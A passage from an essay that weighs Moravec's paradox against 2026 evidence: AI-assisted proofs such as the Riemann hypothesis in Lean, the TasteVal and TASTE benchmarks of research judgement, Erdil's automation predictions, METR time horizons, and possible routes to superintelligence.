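Speed makes communication easier, because fewer minds can do the same amount of thinking. A thousand copies of a mind running at normal speed have 499,500 links between them, while ten copies running a hundred times as fast have only 45. Copies also share a vocabulary and many assumptions, so they should have less to explain to one another. Fast copies might even be able to keep up with the reading in a whole scientific field.

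Running minds faster also shortens sequential thinking but not experiments, as with the emulated chemists. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, progress might be only 50 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, this would mean that only 2% of the work stayed at its old speed. That share seems low for a field in which researchers wait for long training runs, although Yudkowsky expects them to switch to smaller experiments.

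Copies of one mind may duplicate more effort than people do. People with different backgrounds often have the same idea, and identical minds would do so more often unless somebody gave them different starting points. That would mean a lower λ for copies than for people. Copies would also find new discoveries harder to make if the easy ones are already gone.

The 1999 chess game is a small example of this trade between speed and variety. Krush recommended the losing pawn advance on move 54, and a thousand copies of her would probably have recommended it too. Another of the experts, 16-year-old Étienne Bacrot, suggested the move that could have saved the game. But the experts had only 12 hours to study each position. A single Krush running a hundred times as fast would have had the equivalent of 50 days, and might have found Bacrot's move herself.

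## What the gap implies for timelines and design routes

How soon anyone builds a superintelligence depends partly on the order in which machines acquire human abilities. In 2014, Katja Grace asked her reading group to imagine that machines could already see and had common sense. Would activities such as research then be easy to automate, as board games had been, or hard, as seeing had been? The answer affects timelines because a machine that can do AI research can help build its successor, whether or not it can do everyday physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

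### What people expected in 2014

One participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group* guessed that people do far less computation when they reason than when they see. If so, computers were already fast enough to do research, but nobody knew which computation they should do. People had worked that out for chess, but getting a machine to work it out for a new subject still seemed out of reach.

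Another participant doubted Knuth's view that thinking was the easy part, because people still did mathematical research, programming and debugging, even though none of these needs eyes or hands and a machine that could program would have been worth a fortune. Someone else replied that writing code was the easy part of programming compared with finding out what the program had to do, including requirements the customer hadn't thought to mention.

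The group also discussed a suspicion, which Bostrom reports, that common sense and language understanding are "AI-complete", meaning that solving either would be as hard as building a complete human-level AI. The term is modeled on a precise idea in computer science, where a fast method for any one "NP-complete" problem would give a fast method for all the others. A participant objected that nobody had shown how to convert a solution to one AI problem into a solution to another, such as by using a machine that understood language perfectly to build one that proves theorems. Without such a method, the argument seemed to be only that the problems were the same because both were very hard. Another participant accepted AI-completeness in a "rather trivial sense", because a machine can match a competent speaker only if it has most of a competent person's other mental abilities.

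Developers have since found something like the missing conversion by taking models that had learned to predict text and training them further to write programs and do mathematics. But the conversion is incomplete, since the same kind of model still misreads pictures and needs a great deal of extra training to move a robot's hand. A defender of AI-completeness could reply that the models therefore don't fully understand language yet. That reply is hard to refute, but it makes AI-completeness nearly useless for forecasting, because nobody could tell that common sense had been solved until everything else had been too.

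### Proofs that a computer can check

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, without a paper explaining it.

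The proof's 17 million lines are too many for anyone to read in a day, but they are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day. Together, the checks it went through are about as close to a perfect verifier as anyone has built. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that volunteers also used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem the code proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis and not something similar. They then ran the proof through several checking programs, two of which come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

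A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each of which involves three of them. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method needs at least this many steps:

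2^(c × n)

The new method's exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough puzzles it needs fewer steps than any such formula gives. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support. Anthropic found its own refutation at about the same time. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of this refutation without human input while writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words.

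Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that "large enough" means at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and that OpenAI's best version tries every possibility on any smaller puzzle. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The refutation is an important theorem, but it won't help anyone solve a real puzzle faster.

AI also fails at most of the hard mathematics people give it. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems on a single night in October 2026, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the company's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, so it had presumably attempted more than 3,700. P versus NP, the most famous problem still open, is roughly the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that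 Wears the Crown* (2026) cautions against expecting AI to settle it soon.

In mathematics, as with board games, machines managed research before they had fully learned to see. GPT-6 Astra was still getting nearly three quarters of HumanSightBench's counting questions wrong. Grace's question had assumed that machines would learn to see first.

### Choosing the next experiment

Most research has no proof checker, so a scientist has to choose an experiment, wait for the result and decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do this in AI research. Its eight tasks were open-ended problems, such as choosing better training data for a language model. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote all the code and ran the experiments on a single graphics chip.

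The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions and with the same coding agent. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task, using this ratio:

computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

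Since December 2025, the leading models' ratio has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that, so they are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result with less computing. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months both before and since then.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model label 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted. None contained a component missing from the published literature, and most tuned a known method or combined several. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either, so this result doesn't show that people are more inventive. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Claude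 Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### When nobody can check the answer

TasteVal is still a favourable test for machines, because a program scores every attempt and someone else has chosen the problem. When the researchers hid the scores from the models on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the human experts could see their scores. Still, we would expect such a drop if much of the models' skill depended on quick, accurate feedback.

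Choices of which problems to work on are harder to score, because the results may take years and nobody learns what the rejected project would have found. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used experts' opinions instead. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. A human expert would agree with these judgements an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the model did little better than chance, if at all.

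Experts can be wrong about which proposals are good, and the test predates Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But the results fit a pattern in which AI did best when a computer could fully check the work, fairly well when it received a reliable score, and worst when it had only its own judgement.

The mathematical results do show some judgement without a verifier. Lean can confirm that a finished proof is right, but it can't assess whether a half-formed idea is worth pursuing, so no program could have checked Claude's late suggestion to Alpöge at the time. A mathematician who follows a bad suggestion eventually finds out, but someone who follows bad advice about which company to start or which law to pass may never learn what the alternative would have achieved.

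### Erdil's list after two years

In December 2024, Erdil used his version of Moravec's paradox to predict which work AI would automate relatively early and which late. He expected it to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, relatively early, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to come late.

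The mathematical proofs and TasteVal support the prediction about research, at least for work with clear scores. The prediction about software also looks right. In TasteVal, even the human experts had an AI agent write their code, which would have been unusual in 2024.

AI has partly succeeded at art. The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, about a third of all new uploads. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% couldn't tell such songs from human ones. But AI-generated songs made up only around 0.5% of listening on Deezer, so machines had automated the production of songs far more than the job of a popular musician.

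The evidence on management is weakest. Lead agents already assign work to other agents, but running a company also means dealing with people, laws and decisions whose results take years to appear. Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, partly because it would have little data to learn from. It is hard to say whether this prediction was right.

The prediction for the late group has held up so far. The closest robots to a plumber or mechanic are probably Physical Intelligence's, which succeeded in about half their attempts at a set of household tasks. Surgical automation is further along than Erdil's ranking might suggest. In 2025, a Johns Hopkins University team reported that a robot had completed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal without human control on all eight pig organs tested. The organs were not in living animals, so they couldn't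 bleed or move with breathing.

Erdil also warned that working in person does not always require dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists usually work face to face, but he did not expect their jobs to be protected the way a plumber's is.

### Whether the paradox predicts anything

In January 2026, Narayanan claimed in AI as Normal Technology that Moravec's paradox has no predictive power, because it reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. Erdil's list is some evidence against this, since its order has mostly held for two years. But the prediction wasn't very risky, because by the end of 2024 language models were already good at code and improving quickly at mathematics. Anyone who extended those trends would have produced much the same list without mentioning evolution.

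Narayanan's explanation, that machines do best where they can check their attempts, also predicts early success in mathematics and software. To separate the two accounts, we need work that is new in evolutionary terms but has no verifier, such as judging research proposals. Erdil's account suggests that this should be fairly easy to automate, because the skill is recent and people differ greatly in ability, while Narayanan's suggests that it should be hard. The TASTE result favours Narayanan's account, although one test of 92 pairs can't settle the matter.

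His claim therefore still holds against the slogan that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, but it goes too far against the narrower observation about perception and movement, which still helps predict where a new model will be unreliable. Narayanan also wrote that much of his work rests on superhuman AI reasoning being a myth. He can reasonably reply that mathematics is a closed world with complete rules, but superhuman AI reasoning is no longer a myth in mathematics.

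He was right to warn that the paradox might give people false comfort about robotics, since robots completed Holson's household tasks much sooner than Holson expected.

### Why one date is misleading

Asking when AI will reach human level assumes that its abilities will all reach that level at the same time. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared progress in several fields using a measure it calls the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

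METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR considered the estimates rough, and the levels are now out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative.

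A factor of 40 to 100 is only five to seven doublings. If ability at both kinds of task doubles every four months, using a screen is about two years behind writing software. The slower rate in driving matters more. Over two years, an ability that doubles every four months improves 64-fold, while driving, at 0.6 doublings a year, improves by a factor of 2.3. The gap between them keeps widening even though both are improving.

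Surveys of AI researchers also show that forecasts depend on what the researchers are asked. In a 2016 survey led by Grace, 352 researchers estimated when AI would be able to do individual tasks. Their typical estimate was 2027 for driving a truck, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for working as a surgeon. They expected AI to drive trucks well before it could write bestsellers, which is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox would suggest. They expected AI to write high-school essays only in 2026, about four years after ChatGPT could do it.

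Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why taking over occupations should take 69 years longer. Surveys like this one are now better evidence of how experts forecast than of when machines will reach these milestones.

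Experts can be badly wrong about their own subject too. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of one of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he hadn't imagined that AI would find the proofs itself in less than five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, although he still believes P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

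Even a forecast based on measurements can change a lot when one number changes. Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, which predicts how quickly AI will speed up its own development. The middle estimate for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the model's probability that better research judgement alone could sustain accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement in the largest AI projects improves as fast as it does on small tasks with quick, reliable scores. If judgement improves more slowly where scores are unreliable, the estimate moves back toward mid-2030.

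In 2014, a participant in Grace's group pointed out a further problem with using a single date. A system that is much worse than people at some things can still be extremely dangerous, so checking whether it can do everything a person can is the wrong test. For example, the date when AI can find flaws in a bank's software matters to the bank even if the AI still can't do a simple task like making tea.

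### Five ways to get the hard skills

The possible routes to superintelligence differ mainly in where they get the abilities that nobody can write down.

| Route | What it borrows | What its builders must supply | What delays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct programming | Whatever people can state as rules | Seeing, movement and common sense | Writing the rules and finding their exceptions |
| Learning | Skills that leave traces in text, images or recordings | Skills with few records, and dependable vision | Shortage of data, computing power and verifiers |
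| Emulation | All the skills of a particular brain | A sufficiently accurate copy | Recording living brain cells, and computing power |
| Organised people | Human sight, movement and common sense | Ways to divide the work and combine the results | Communication, training and the speed of thought |
| Organised agents | The skills of trained models, including their gaps | Division of work, varied mistakes and good checks | The quality of the models and verifiers |

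Direct programming has to supply more than any other route, and it has the worst record. The Riemann proof is about as large as Cyc's whole collection of rules, so the obstacle is now checking that much formal material rather than writing it. Lean can confirm that a step in a proof follows from the ones before, but no program can confirm that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter. Ordinary programs are still essential to the other routes, where they count votes, run tests and check proofs.

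The strongest systems learned most of what they can do. The skills they still lack are largely ones for which training data is scarce, and developers can fill some of these gaps faster than others. They can pay people to label more pictures, or they can generate new ones by computer. Recording how people handle objects takes physical work and time, although Physical Intelligence needed little extra recording for most tasks once its model had been trained broadly on moving objects.

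Brain emulation copies more from humans than any other route but is the furthest from working. One participant in the 2014 discussion expected it to need so much computing power that it would be at most a transitional form of AI. Progress in machine learning may now make it unnecessary even as a transition.

Organised people have no missing skills and are available now, but they are slow, and adding more of them brings diminishing returns. They are more likely to contribute to a superintelligence by doing the tasks that machines do badly.

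Organised agents are built from learned models, so the two routes are hardly rivals. Improving a model improves every agent that uses it. A large team of agents can also finish work sooner. According to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. A single agent would need about 100 years to do that much work.

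### Whether research has to wait for robots

A machine that can't fill a kettle might still do AI research better than any person. A participant in the 2014 group argued that an AI brilliant at programming and engineering but poor at ordinary social life could improve itself faster than a balanced one. TasteVal makes this more plausible, because designing experiments on a computer doesn't require physical skills. The modest version of the assembly claim requires only AI research, so it may not need robots.

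Better prediction could also reduce the number of experiments, because researchers can skip an experiment if they already know how it will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. They compared the models with a simple guess that the score would be the same as last time. The best model had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

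The argument for waiting is that knowledge about the physical world has to come from the physical world. Narayanan notes that AI can't quickly become superhuman at medicine, because it is limited by what anyone knows about medicine. Faster thinking would not shorten a drug trial or speed up the emulated chemists' reactions. AI research has physical limits too. Opus 5.5 still needed about 17 hours on a graphics chip to match the best expert, the largest models need far more chip time, and someone has to build the factories that make the chips.

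However, most of this delay is not caused by a lack of robots. An AI without hands could send instructions to laboratory technicians and factory workers, much as the medical student in the flash organization experiment directed freelancers he had never met. A patient in a drug trial needs just as long to recover whether a person or a robot gives the injection. Robots would matter most when there were too few workers, for example to run a million laboratory experiments at once or to build chip factories faster than companies could train staff.

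Superintelligence in mathematics, software and some AI research could therefore come well before robots that can do a plumber's job. In chemistry and medicine, AI may soon propose better experiments than people do, but the pace of progress will still depend on how long experiments take and how many can run at once. A system that was superhuman in such fields but still misread photographs wouldn't fully meet Bostrom's definition. It might be able to help close that gap, though, because improving how machines see and move is also AI research, and much of that work is done on computers.
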